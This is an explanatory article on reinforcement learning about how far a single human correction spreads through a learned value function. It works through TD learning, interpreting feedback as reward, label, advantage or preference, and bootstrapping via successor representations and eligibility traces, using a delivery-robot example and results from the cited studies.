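# How far one human correction should spread through a learned value function

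## Background: corrections, value functions and the question of reach

Many AI systems learn partly from people who correct them. A correction is one piece of human feedback about one situation, such as taking over the controls, giving a score, showing a better action or writing a remark. These systems have to act in far more situations than people could correct, so learning has to extend each correction to situations the person never saw. How far a correction spreads depends on the learning method, and the result may not match what the person had in mind.

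Suppose a supervisor stops a delivery robot halfway up a wet ramp. She may have been worried only about that ramp, which has a worn surface. She may think the robot should stay off all ramps, or off wet floors, including flat ones. Or the ramp may have been harmless, and the mistake came two minutes earlier, when the robot left the covered walkway and took the outdoor route. The log fits all of these explanations equally well, so it doesn't show in which other situations the robot should now behave differently, or by how much.

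### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the rewards it receives while acting. The state is the situation at one moment. For the robot, it might include position, battery charge and a floor sensor reading. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as driving forward. A policy, written π, is the rule that assigns actions (or probabilities of actions) to states. After each action, the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, a single number. The robot's designers might choose +10 for a delivered parcel and −10 for a trip that a supervisor has to stop.

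Immediate reward is a poor guide to action. Driving along an empty corridor earns nothing, yet the parcel arrives only if the robot does it. The agent therefore needs an estimate of what is still to come, and that estimate is the value function. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a state s as the expected sum of all rewards from s onwards, with a discount for delay:

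V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over all chance outcomes while the agent follows its policy. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. A related function, Q(s, a), gives the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

Murphy shows the effect of γ with five squares in a row. The two end squares finish the episode. Entering one of them, the goal, pays 1, and every other move pays nothing. For an agent that acts as well as possible, a step towards the goal has these values:

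| Starting square | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps away | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Three steps away | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |

At γ = 0, the agent considers only the reward from its next move. The goal affects the value of every state when γ = 1, but the agent gains nothing by reaching it sooner. From the middle square, a step in the wrong direction is also worth 1, because the agent can turn round later. The intermediate setting favours the shortest path. Murphy treats γ as a design decision, like the reward. The choice also matters for corrections, because γ limits how much trouble on the ramp lowers the value of states many steps before it.

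Everything after the first step is itself a value, so the long sum folds into a short recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the next step and s′ is the state in which that step ends. The value of a state equals the average immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. The true value function satisfies this equation at every state, so each state's value depends on the values of the states that can follow it. If the ramp is worth less than the robot's estimate, so is the path leading onto it, unless the policy changes and the robot turns off before the ramp.

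### Learning values from experience

An agent rarely knows the probabilities it would need to compute that average, so it has to learn from experience. In one approach, Monte Carlo estimation, the agent waits until the episode ends, adds up the discounted rewards and moves its estimate towards the total. Murphy notes that these totals vary a great deal between episodes because each is a sum of many random rewards.

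Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, does not wait. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits its formal statement to Richard Sutton in 1988 and describes it as a way of solving the Bellman equation through many small, noisy steps, without ever estimating the probabilities of moving between states. After a single move from s to s′ with reward r, the agent computes the TD error δ and adjusts its estimate:

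δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

The target is r + γV(s′). The TD error is the difference between the target and the current estimate, and the learning rate η sets how much of that difference one update closes. Since V(s′) is itself an estimate, the method uses one estimate to update another, which is called bootstrapping.

Suppose the robot values the ramp at 4 when the supervisor stops it, and the designers count the stop as a reward of −10 that ends the trip. Nothing follows the end of a trip, so the next state's value is 0, the target is −10 and the TD error is −14. With a learning rate of 0.1 the ramp's value falls by 1.4, to 2.6. (Scoring a stop as −10 is already an interpretation of what the supervisor did, and other systems treat the same event differently.)

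The robot may well take the ramp again tomorrow. Many agents pick the action with the highest estimated value, and if the alternative is a slow lift valued at 2, the ramp still ranks higher. A change in value alters such an agent's behaviour only when it changes which action ranks highest. When two options have almost equal values, even a tiny change can do this.

### Two routes from one state to others

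The example assumed a table that stores one number per state, so each update changes only one entry. The correction can still reach earlier states through later updates. When the robot next drives from the path onto the ramp, the target for the path includes the ramp's lowered value, so the path's value falls too.

Tables are hopeless for most real tasks. A robot with a camera will hardly ever meet exactly the same state twice, and a table would have nothing to offer in a new one. Engineers therefore use function approximation, which computes every value from one shared set of parameters w, typically the weights of a neural network. Murphy gives the corresponding TD update:

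w ← w + ηδ∇V(s)

The gradient ∇V(s) lists how strongly each parameter affects the value of s, and the update changes each parameter in proportion to that effect. The second way a correction spreads is through shared parameters. Other states' values depend on the same parameters, so an update made for one state also changes the values of others, and the overlap between their gradients predicts by how much.

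In the simplest form of function approximation, a designer sorts states into groups and stores one number for each group. If the robot has a single number for ramps, the stop lowers the value of every ramp by 1.4, wet or dry. If the designer grouped states by floor condition instead, the stop lowers the value of a puddled lobby and leaves dry ramps unchanged. The designer chose the grouping before the supervisor pressed the button, so the supervisor's reasons for stopping the robot played no part in it. A neural network has no explicit list of groups. Training determines which states it represents as similar, and this can change as training continues.

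When states share parameters, there are usually far fewer parameters than states, so the value estimates cannot all be exact, and improving one often makes another worse. TD learning with a table converges to the correct values under standard conditions, but Murphy notes that it may diverge with a nonlinear approximator such as a neural network.

In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) use "interference" to mean the degree to which an update at one state influences predictions at others. They treat it as a necessary condition for generalization, because training on familiar states can't improve predictions at unfamiliar ones without changing them. They also cite experiments on classic control tasks in which methods with weak interference learned faster and more stably. Those methods are stable because they treat states more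 or less independently, which also limits what they can carry over to new observations. With no interference at all, a value function would behave like a table with a separate entry for each state.

### Reach, and two ways of getting it wrong

The reach of a correction is how much it changes predictions or behaviour, and how far from the corrected case those changes extend. Reach is broader than interference because it also includes changes that arrive later through bootstrapping and changes in what the agent does. A distant case may be many steps earlier or look very different. For a language model, it may be a prompt on another subject.

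A correction overgeneralizes when it changes behaviour where it should not. If the supervisor objected to the water, a robot that now refuses dry ramps has overgeneralized. A correction undergeneralizes when it fails to change behaviour where it should, as when the robot avoids that one ramp in the rain but drives up another wet ramp. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) gives a classroom example of undergeneralization. A pupil who has memorized the multiplication tables can quickly recall the listed products, but only one who has learned how to multiply can handle a new pair of numbers.

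One correction can spread both too widely and too narrowly in the same robot. The robot may refuse dry ramps and still speed across wet tiles. Making the update larger or smaller would not fix this, because the change went in the wrong direction. An engineer can measure a correction's reach by comparing the robot before and after it, but judging whether that reach is too wide or too narrow requires knowing what the supervisor meant. Refusing dry ramps is an error if she meant water, but correct if she meant ramps.

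### Explicit and implicit value in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) applies the vocabulary above by treating each token as an action and the context available before the model generates it as the state. The model is the policy. A value function would then estimate, from an unfinished answer, how much reward the finished one will earn.

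Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns a value function by training a separate network, called the critic, alongside the language model. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the case where a correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the discount factor γ is 1. An ideal critic's output is then the probability that an unfinished answer will turn out correct. They tested a critic from a mathematics training run on 1,024 answers cut off at various lengths. Its score for ranking different attempts at the same problem started close to chance and rose to 0.84 after 4,096 tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

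The same critic was biased against longer answers, scoring them lower than shorter answers to the same problem with the same outcome. A language model that received the critic's raw score as its reward stopped reasoning. Because the value estimate was in a separate network, Li and colleagues could measure the bias and adjust for it.

Even an explicit critic does not have to bootstrap. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes critics that learn from TD(λ) targets, which blend the observed outcome with the critic's own later estimates. When λ = 1, the target is the outcome alone. Li et al. and Wei et al. both train their critics with λ = 1, so the final reward goes directly to every position in the answer instead of propagating back one step at a time.

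Other methods have no critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and scores each by comparing its reward with the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same score. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, citing memory use, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. Interest in critics has since returned. Wei and colleagues also compared more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally led when each update used few samples, while GRPO caught up or overtook it in many settings with larger batches, so both designs will probably stay in use.

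*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity, and the group average does estimate what a prompt is worth under the current policy. But each estimate covers one prompt and is used for one update. No lasting function stores it, so there is no separate set of value estimates through which a correction could spread.

A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a value function predicts that score partway through. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) distinguishes two arrangements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train an explicit reward model and then optimize the language model against it. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), they fine-tune the language model directly on people's choices between answers, with no separate reward model and no explicit reinforcement-learning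 phase (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). The preferences are then present only in the probabilities the model gives to different answers.

It is possible to read a reward back out of those probabilities. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across differing preferences, uses this score for an answer y to a prompt x:

score(x, y) = Σ [log π(tᵢ | cᵢ) − log π_ref(tᵢ | cᵢ)]

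The sum runs over the answer's tokens tᵢ, each with the context cᵢ before it. π is the model after DPO, and π_ref is the reference model from before. An answer scores high if DPO made it more likely. In one of the benchmark's comparisons, a DPO-trained Llama model that scored answers this way averaged 55.4, while the explicit reward models InternLM2-7B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 61.9 and 70.0. These models differ in more than the form of the reward, so the gap alone is weak evidence about implicit rewards. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* isolates the effect of the reward's form more carefully. Its analysis and experiments identify a cause of implicit rewards' poorer generalization, which suggests that where a preference is stored affects how it spreads.

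DPO therefore has a formal link to a reward for whole answers. Treating the same probabilities as a value function, with an estimate for every unfinished answer, requires a further argument, and ordinary fine-tuning on corrected text does not involve a reward at all. Experiments in which one training example changes the other answers of a model trained in either way are experiments on a policy, so they apply to value functions only by analogy unless someone shows a formal link. The analogy is good for shared parameters, which carry changes from one input to another in any neural network, but poor for bootstrapping, because a model with no value estimates has nothing to bootstrap from.

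## What the learner takes a correction to mean

Before a robot can learn from "no", an engineer has to decide what kind of quantity the word stands for, and that decision determines much of how far the correction spreads. Suppose the software records −1 when the delivery robot turns off the outdoor path onto the wet ramp. The −1 could be a reward, which is one term in the sum that defines value. It could be the supervisor's overall verdict on the action, including its later consequences. It could also be an advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the robot usually does in that state. If the supervisor steers the robot to the lift, the software can store a preference for the lift over the ramp in that state. A "no" alone is not enough for a preference because it doesn't identify the better action.

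| Interpretation | What the update changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to be summed over time | The value of the action and, through later updates, of the steps leading to it | Situations that do not lead to the action |
| Label on an action's value | The estimate for that action in that state | The steps that led there |
| Advantage | The probability of that action in that state | Any estimate of how good the state itself is |
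| Preference between two actions | The probability of one action relative to the other | How good either action is in absolute terms |

If γ is 0.9 and the robot keeps to the same route, the reward interpretation lowers the value by 0.9 one step before the turn and by about 0.35 ten steps before it. The other three interpretations give the learner no reason to change anything at those earlier steps. The table is for a learner that stores each state separately. If states share parameters, any of these updates can also change what the learner has stored about similar states.

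The first two interpretations are the same when γ = 0, since the sum then contains only the immediate reward. This is why *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER, the standard example of the labelling approach, as a method that replaces the task's reward with predicted human feedback.

### Feedback as a label

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. From these key presses the agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the trainer's feedback on action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction. After feedback h, the learner adjusts Ĥ to reduce this error:

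error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

Unlike the TD error, this error does not depend on an estimate of the future. The task becomes ordinary supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples.

The justification is that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects of an action. If she sees that the robot is heading for trouble, she can object at the turn, and the learner does not have to work out which earlier step was to blame. The argument depends on her objecting in time. If she says "no" at the ramp but the mistake was leaving the covered walkway two minutes earlier, TAMER still attaches the "no" to the ramp. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results to future work.

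They did allow for the trainer's reaction time. In Mountain Car, one of their test tasks, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the software spread each key press evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, which covers about three actions. When the trainer pressed nothing, the learner changed nothing, because she might have stopped paying attention.

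Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared them with a learner that had no human feedback, which peaked at 50 lines after 120 games. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better on average than a well-tuned TD learner for the first five episodes, after which the TD learner caught up. Human labels therefore greatly reduced the early practice needed, but they did not produce the best final play.

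### Adding feedback up over time

An agent that considers only immediate feedback needs guidance at every step. Its model can represent a policy but not the goal behind it. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) investigated whether an agent could learn more by treating feedback as reward and taking future reward into account.

Researchers who program a reward function rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9, but earlier projects that used human feedback often set it to 0.7 or 0.75, and TAMER in effect used 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept 13% of its weight.

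Knox and Stone traced the pattern to generous trainers. In an earlier study of a simulated cooking task, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative feedback during the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. In records from Tetris and Mountain Car, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback overall. Those 45 included eight people whose Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

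This generosity causes problems when the agent gives weight to future rewards. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards a goal and nothing for other steps, in a task that ends at the goal. From one square away, finishing gives a return of 1. Stepping back and forth forever gives γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which is about 50 at γ = 0.99. Finishing gives the higher return only if γ is below about 0.62. At γ = 1 the loop's return is infinite, so no finite bonus at the goal can exceed it. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

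Their first test reused feedback models from 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents with TAMER. When a new agent maximized the summed feedback, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. But those people had been training short-sighted agents, and they might have responded differently to a far-sighted one.

The second test therefore used live trainers. Knox and Stone recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The agents had a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. They used VI-TAMER, an algorithm that learns a model of the trainer's feedback and applies the Bellman equation to every square about 40 times per step. This kept the agent's behaviour close to the best possible under the current feedback model, so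 poor planning could not explain a failure. Training stopped after five arrivals at the goal or 300 steps.

Success fell as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was clear even with only 42 usable participants (p = 0.0006), and 35 of the 42 feedback models contained a positive circuit. The trainers adapted their feedback to γ. All of them gave mostly positive feedback at γ = 0, while most gave mainly negative feedback at 0.99 and 1. One participant at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, half of the trainers who gave mainly negative feedback had created a positive circuit.

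Only negative feedback would remove the loops, but it would also make any ending attractive. If a pit is closer than the goal, an agent that loses a point at every step does best by falling into the pit, so the trainer needs a way to mark some endings as bad.

Knox and Stone instead made the task continuing, meaning that it had no end. The step into the goal took the agent back to the start, where it could earn more reward. For the generous trainer above, going round the whole route now earns +1 at every step, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, while the back-and-forth loop is still worth about 50. In an experiment with 107 usable participants, agents did about equally well at every γ below 1, and the share that completed all five trips was highest at 0.99.

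The far-sighted agents had also learned more than a single route. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained agents from each of ten squares off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the goal from all ten. When the best path was blocked, nine of those 19 found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at γ = 0 or 0.7. Summing the feedback had given a value to squares the trainer never singled out, based on where those squares led. The off-path test may be confounded, because agents with different discount factors may have visited those squares more or less often during training.

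These results came from a task small enough for the agent to update every square constantly. In another experiment, Knox and Stone used a planner that focused on states near the agent, as planners in large tasks generally have to. The median number of steps before the first arrival rose from 70 to 250. All values started at zero and most feedback was positive, so familiar squares looked better than unexplored ones and the agent tended to stay near them. Knox and Stone recommended a low γ for practical systems but regarded far-sighted learning as more promising for research.

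### Feedback relative to current behaviour

TAMER and VI-TAMER both assume that a trainer judges an action the same way whatever the agent has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. For two rounds the dog followed a fixed script that varied by group. It walked straight through the green squares, took a permitted detour or took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all participants rated the same first step from the same square, on a scale from −50 to 50.

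| The dog's first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step in round three |
|---|---|
| Through the green squares | 9.8 |
| Permitted detour | −18.3 |
| Shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the same step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. A model that predicts feedback from the state and action alone can't represent this difference.

The advantage interpretation can. For a policy π, the advantage of action a in state s is

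A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the robot has three routes to the same office, worth 1, 3 and 5. If it almost always takes the worst, choosing the middle route has an advantage of about +2. Once it has learned to take the best, the same choice has an advantage of about −2. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers do something similar when they praise a rough attempt early on and later stop accepting it. The formula also matches trainers' habits of giving stronger feedback for larger changes in behaviour and gradually withdrawing praise for what the learner already does reliably.

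The experiment supports the claim that feedback depends on the policy more strongly than the claim that feedback equals the advantage. When a dog repeats its usual detour, the advantage is exactly zero, but trainers gave an average of −18.3. Dogs that had become worse received slightly milder feedback than dogs that had not changed, although the difference was not statistically significant. Trainers seem to have expected progress, which the advantage formula does not include.

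MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on the advantage interpretation and named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Actor-critic methods use the critic's TD error as an estimate of the advantage of the latest action. COACH has no critic and uses the person's feedback f in place of the TD error:

w ← w + ηf∇log π(a | s)

The parameters w here belong to the policy. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If the feedback equals the advantage, the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. In practice the trainer has to judge the agent's current policy by watching the agent.

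The same praise can produce opposite updates under the two interpretations. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still near a ball, giving it many quick rewards that added up to a large signal. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward, it immediately drove forward. Under TAMER, the small reward was a new, lower label for staying, so the estimate for staying fell below the estimate for driving. With COACH, any positive reward makes staying more likely.

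COACH learned all five behaviours in the robot study, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer had to build up from parts. The comparison is informal because one of the researchers did the training and used techniques suited to COACH.

In the robot study, the trainer could also choose how far back feedback applied. COACH keeps a fading record of recent decisions, called an eligibility trace, and applies each piece of feedback to all of them. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, the weight on past decisions halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a special +4 reward, the weight took nearly four minutes to halve, longer than any of the behaviours took to train. The trainer used +4 to reinforce the whole sequence of turning to the cylinder, approaching it and stopping.

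### Preferences and the stretch of time they cover

A person who compares two pieces of behaviour might be comparing the rewards collected or the quality of the decisions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two short paths that each lose 2 points. One makes the best possible progress towards the goal, while the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than it could have been. People who add up reward should be indifferent between the paths, while people who judge decisions should prefer the first. Earlier work by Knox and colleagues found that the model based on decision quality fits human choices better.

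The standard training method assumes that people add up reward. If they actually judge decisions, the method learns the optimal advantage function, which compares each action with the best available one instead of the agent's usual one. Knox and colleagues asked what happens when software then uses that function as a reward. If the function is learned perfectly, this does no harm, because the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score below 0. An agent that adds up the scores therefore still makes the right choices, whatever its discount factor.

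Estimation errors bring back the problem of loops. If an error gives some loop a positive total, an agent with γ = 1 will circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will seek an ending even where it should carry on. Treating the function as reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those.

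Knox and colleagues apply the same argument to chatbots. When developers optimize a chatbot against a reward model, they commonly treat each reply separately, as though γ were 0 from one turn to the next. This is hard to justify if the model's scores are rewards, because a reply can affect everything that follows. If the scores are advantages, they already include the later consequences, so later scores don't need to be added.

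A takeover shows that one action was better than another at a particular moment, but the same comparison may hold for a while before or after it. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends the comparison to later states. When a person takes over, the method predicts where the agent would have gone had it kept repeating the rejected action. It records the person's action as better than the agent's in the current state and in the next L predicted states. In a driving simulator with a human supervisor, the method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for Proxy Value Propagation, an earlier method that learns values from takeovers.

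The best horizon in the driving task was L = 4, or 0.4 seconds. A shorter horizon missed some of the dangerous states, and a much longer one applied the correction where the person would have done something else. Cai and colleagues also prove a bound on the agent's shortfall that includes both effects. Increasing L reduces the mismatch between the states in the training data and those the agent will visit, but makes the preferences less accurate.

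*ChairNav* (2026), a navigation system for powered wheelchairs, extends a user's correction back to what the chair observed during a set period before she grabbed the joystick. It does this because people react slowly, the chair has momentum, and her dissatisfaction may have built up for some time before she took over. For each of those earlier moments, the system constructs a target that leads to the path she later steered onto.

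### The moments before a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, examined what a takeover reveals about the behaviour before it. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Each record contained the robot's planned movement, the moment the person intervened and the movement the person made instead.

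They built pairs of better and worse behaviour from these records and trained a neural network, which they call a value function, to give the better one a higher score. It scores how acceptable the robot's motion is at a given moment for a possible goal, and it learns from comparisons without bootstrapping.

Some pairs came from after the intervention. They compared the person's movement with what the robot would have done, either as two whole trajectories or at 30 matching points along the way. Other pairs came from before the intervention and depended on a hypothesis about what the person had been thinking:

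- Under monotonic decrease, the robot's behaviour seems worse at each moment than at the one before, until the person steps in.
- Under peak-and-drop, it seems to improve up to some point and then gets worse. Nobody observes the peak, so the software alternates between estimating its position and retraining the value function.

For each hypothesis, Wang and Fitzgerald tried comparing only neighbouring moments and comparing moments any distance apart.

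They couldn't observe what people really valued, so they tested the learned functions indirectly. Goal inference measured how well the function identified the place where the robot was supposed to put the object. The score is the KL divergence between the inferred probabilities and a distribution centred on the true goal, and 0 is a perfect match. Correction forecasting measured the average error, in seconds, when a second network used recent values to predict how long it would be until the person intervened. These are the results from the stage at which Wang and Fitzgerald were choosing between designs:

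| Source of the preference pairs | Goal inference (KL divergence) | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole trajectories | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| After: matching points | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Before: decrease, neighbouring moments | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Before: decrease, all pairs | 0.216 | 1.140 |
| Before: peak-and-drop, neighbouring moments | 0.239 | 1.109 |
| Before: peak-and-drop, all pairs | 0.500 | 1.204 |

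The person's movement was the best guide to the goal, at least in point-by-point comparisons, while the run-up to a correction best predicted when the person would intervene. A model with a separate value function for each source had the lowest goal-inference error in the final comparison, and its forecasts were not significantly worse than the best. Most results also held for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

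Monotonic decrease did better than peak-and-drop on both tests. That doesn't prove that people become steadily less satisfied, because peak-and-drop also has to estimate a hidden peak, which may have made it less accurate.

Neighbouring pairs had lower average errors than all pairs in every comparison, although the confidence intervals overlapped for goal inference under monotonic decrease. Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that the timing of a correction is better evidence of local changes than of a ranking of everything the robot did beforehand. Under monotonic decrease, each moment is worse than the one before it, so neighbouring pairs already imply the full ranking. Using all pairs gives distant comparisons more direct weight, which made the results worse. For the robot on the ramp, this favours marking down the last few moments relative to those just before them and offers little support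 for blaming the start of the trip.

Older moments were still useful for forecasting. The forecasting network took the previous ten seconds of values as input, and most versions worked best when the older values kept their full weight. Shuffling the order of the values increased the error for five of the six models in the final comparison, so the network used how the values changed over time as well as their size.

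Wang and Fitzgerald's tests show that the seconds before a takeover contain usable information about a person's judgement. But they did not use the learned values to control a robot, so the tests do not show whether a robot trained on this information would need fewer corrections.

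## Spread to earlier states through bootstrapping

Of the interpretations above, only a reward summed over time gives the learner a reason to lower the value of earlier steps. How far each value falls depends on where that step leads. If the learner keeps a table with one value per state, the correction can spread only through time, and a short derivation gives the exact final change at every state.

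### The final change at each state

Let r(s) be the average reward for the step out of state s, and let P(s, s′) be the probability that this step ends in s′ under the robot's current policy. The Bellman equations for all states then form one matrix equation, which can be solved for the values:

V = r + γPV

V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

Here I is the identity matrix. Suppose a correction changes the rewards by Δr and the robot keeps the same policy. Subtracting the old values from the new ones leaves

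ΔV = (I − γP)⁻¹Δr

This holds for a correction of any size, because the values are a linear function of the rewards. The inverse matrix is easier to read as a series:

M = (I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

The entry of Pⁿ for s and s\* is the probability that a robot starting at s will be at s\* n steps later. M(s, s\*) adds these probabilities up over all n, so it is the expected number of visits to s\* from s, with each visit discounted for its delay. If the correction changes the reward at s\* alone, then

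ΔV(s) = M(s, s\*) × Δr(s\*)

Dayan (1993) introduced M to reinforcement learning as the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, trace its undiscounted relative, the fundamental matrix of a Markov chain, to a 1960 textbook. They also describe M(s, s\*) as a count of all the paths from s to s\*, each weighted by its probability and by a factor of γ for each step. A correction therefore has less effect on states that are farther from the corrected state or less likely to lead to it. If only one in ten trips from the loading bay uses the ramp, the loading bay's value changes by a tenth as much as it would if every trip did.

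Suppose the robot always drives through five squares in order, from s1 to s5, and the trip ends at s5. All rewards are initially 0, so all values are 0, and γ is 0.9. The ramp is s4. After the supervisor objects to it, the software records a reward of −1 every time the robot drives over s4. In the long run, the value of s4 falls by 1, s3 by 0.9, s2 by 0.81 and s1 by 0.729. The value of s5 doesn't change, because the robot never gets from s5 to s4.

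This happens only if the −1 persists. If the robot received it once and earned 0 on every later trip, TD learning would eventually bring all the values back to 0. The example also assumes that the robot keeps moving after the objection, because a stop that ended the trip would change P as well as r.

The discount factor determines how much the correction affects the value of the other decision the supervisor suspects, the turn off the covered walkway two minutes before the ramp. If the robot makes one decision per second and the outdoor route always leads to the ramp, then at γ = 0.99 the value of the state 120 steps earlier falls by 30% of the penalty. At γ = 0.9, it falls by about three millionths of the penalty, too little for a supervisor to notice.

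Each column of M lists how much every state should change because of one possible correction, and each row lists where one state leads. Dayan argued that generalization between states should follow how similar their successors are, and therefore how similar their rows are. Two junctions that both lead to the ramp should lose value together even if they look nothing alike. Corridors in different buildings should not lose value together just because they look identical.

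### How quickly the change arrives

The formula gives the end point of learning, which one-step TD reaches gradually. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first pass along the corridor lowers s4 to −0.5 and changes nothing else, because the robot updated s3 before s4 changed. On the second pass, the target for s3 is 0.9 × −0.5, so s3 falls to −0.225. The third pass is the first to affect s2. After three passes, the changes are −0.875 at s4, −0.45 at s3, −0.101 at s2 and 0 at s1.

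*RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, explains that information moves back one step per episode and that the update it causes shrinks exponentially with the delay. In the corridor, s1 first changes on the fourth pass, by only 0.046. The ramp completes 90% of its change in four passes, but s1 needs twelve. A robot that uses the route once a day would therefore overvalue the start of the route for nearly two weeks.

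Longer targets speed this up. An n-step return adds up the next n rewards and bootstraps only after that:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 1 this is the ordinary TD target. As n approaches the length of the episode, it becomes the Monte Carlo total. TD(λ) blends returns of all lengths, and in the usual notation the n-step return has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, eligibility traces give an efficient way to compute this blend from past experience. The software keeps a number e(s) for every state, similar to the fading record of decisions in COACH. At each step it does the following:

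1. It multiplies every trace by γλ and adds 1 to the trace of the current state.
2. It computes the TD error δ for the step just taken.
3. It changes every value V(s) by ηδe(s).

When the robot first receives the −1 at s4, s3 has a trace of γλ, s2 has (γλ)² and s1 has (γλ)³. A single TD error therefore changes all four values. The table gives the changes after three passes with the same learning rate of 0.5.

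| Method | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0 | −0.101 | −0.45 | −0.875 |
| Two-step returns | −0.365 | −0.405 | −0.788 | −0.875 |
| TD(λ) with λ = 0.9 | −0.556 | −0.648 | −0.754 | −0.875 |
| TD(λ) with λ = 1 | −0.638 | −0.709 | −0.788 | −0.875 |
| End point for all methods | −0.729 | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 |

None of these methods changes s4 any faster, but with λ = 1, every earlier state completes the same share of its change as s4 does. People seem to learn in a similar way. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017) tested whether a single reward reinforces actions more than one step back, and found signs of this in people's choices and physiological responses.

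The corridor favors λ = 1 because nothing in it is random. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem et al., 2020) used a grid in which the agent moved randomly right or down to the far corner and received +1 there with probability 0.2. When the first reward came, in the seventh episode, one-step TD updated only the last state, while TD(λ) with λ = 0.9 updated the whole path of that episode. As more rewards came, TD(λ) learned faster than one-step TD but more erratically.

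An ordinary trace covers only the route the agent has just taken. If a second path also leads onto the ramp, its value doesn't change until the robot next drives along it. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore replaced the trace with its average over all earlier arrivals at the current state. In their grid, the seventh episode's reward also updated paths from the six earlier episodes. They proved that if states contain all the information relevant to the future, the averaged trace produces the same update on average as the ordinary trace, with equal or lower variance. Blier and colleagues showed that the expected trace is proportional to the transpose of the successor matrix, so it carries a correction to the states that tend to come before the corrected one.

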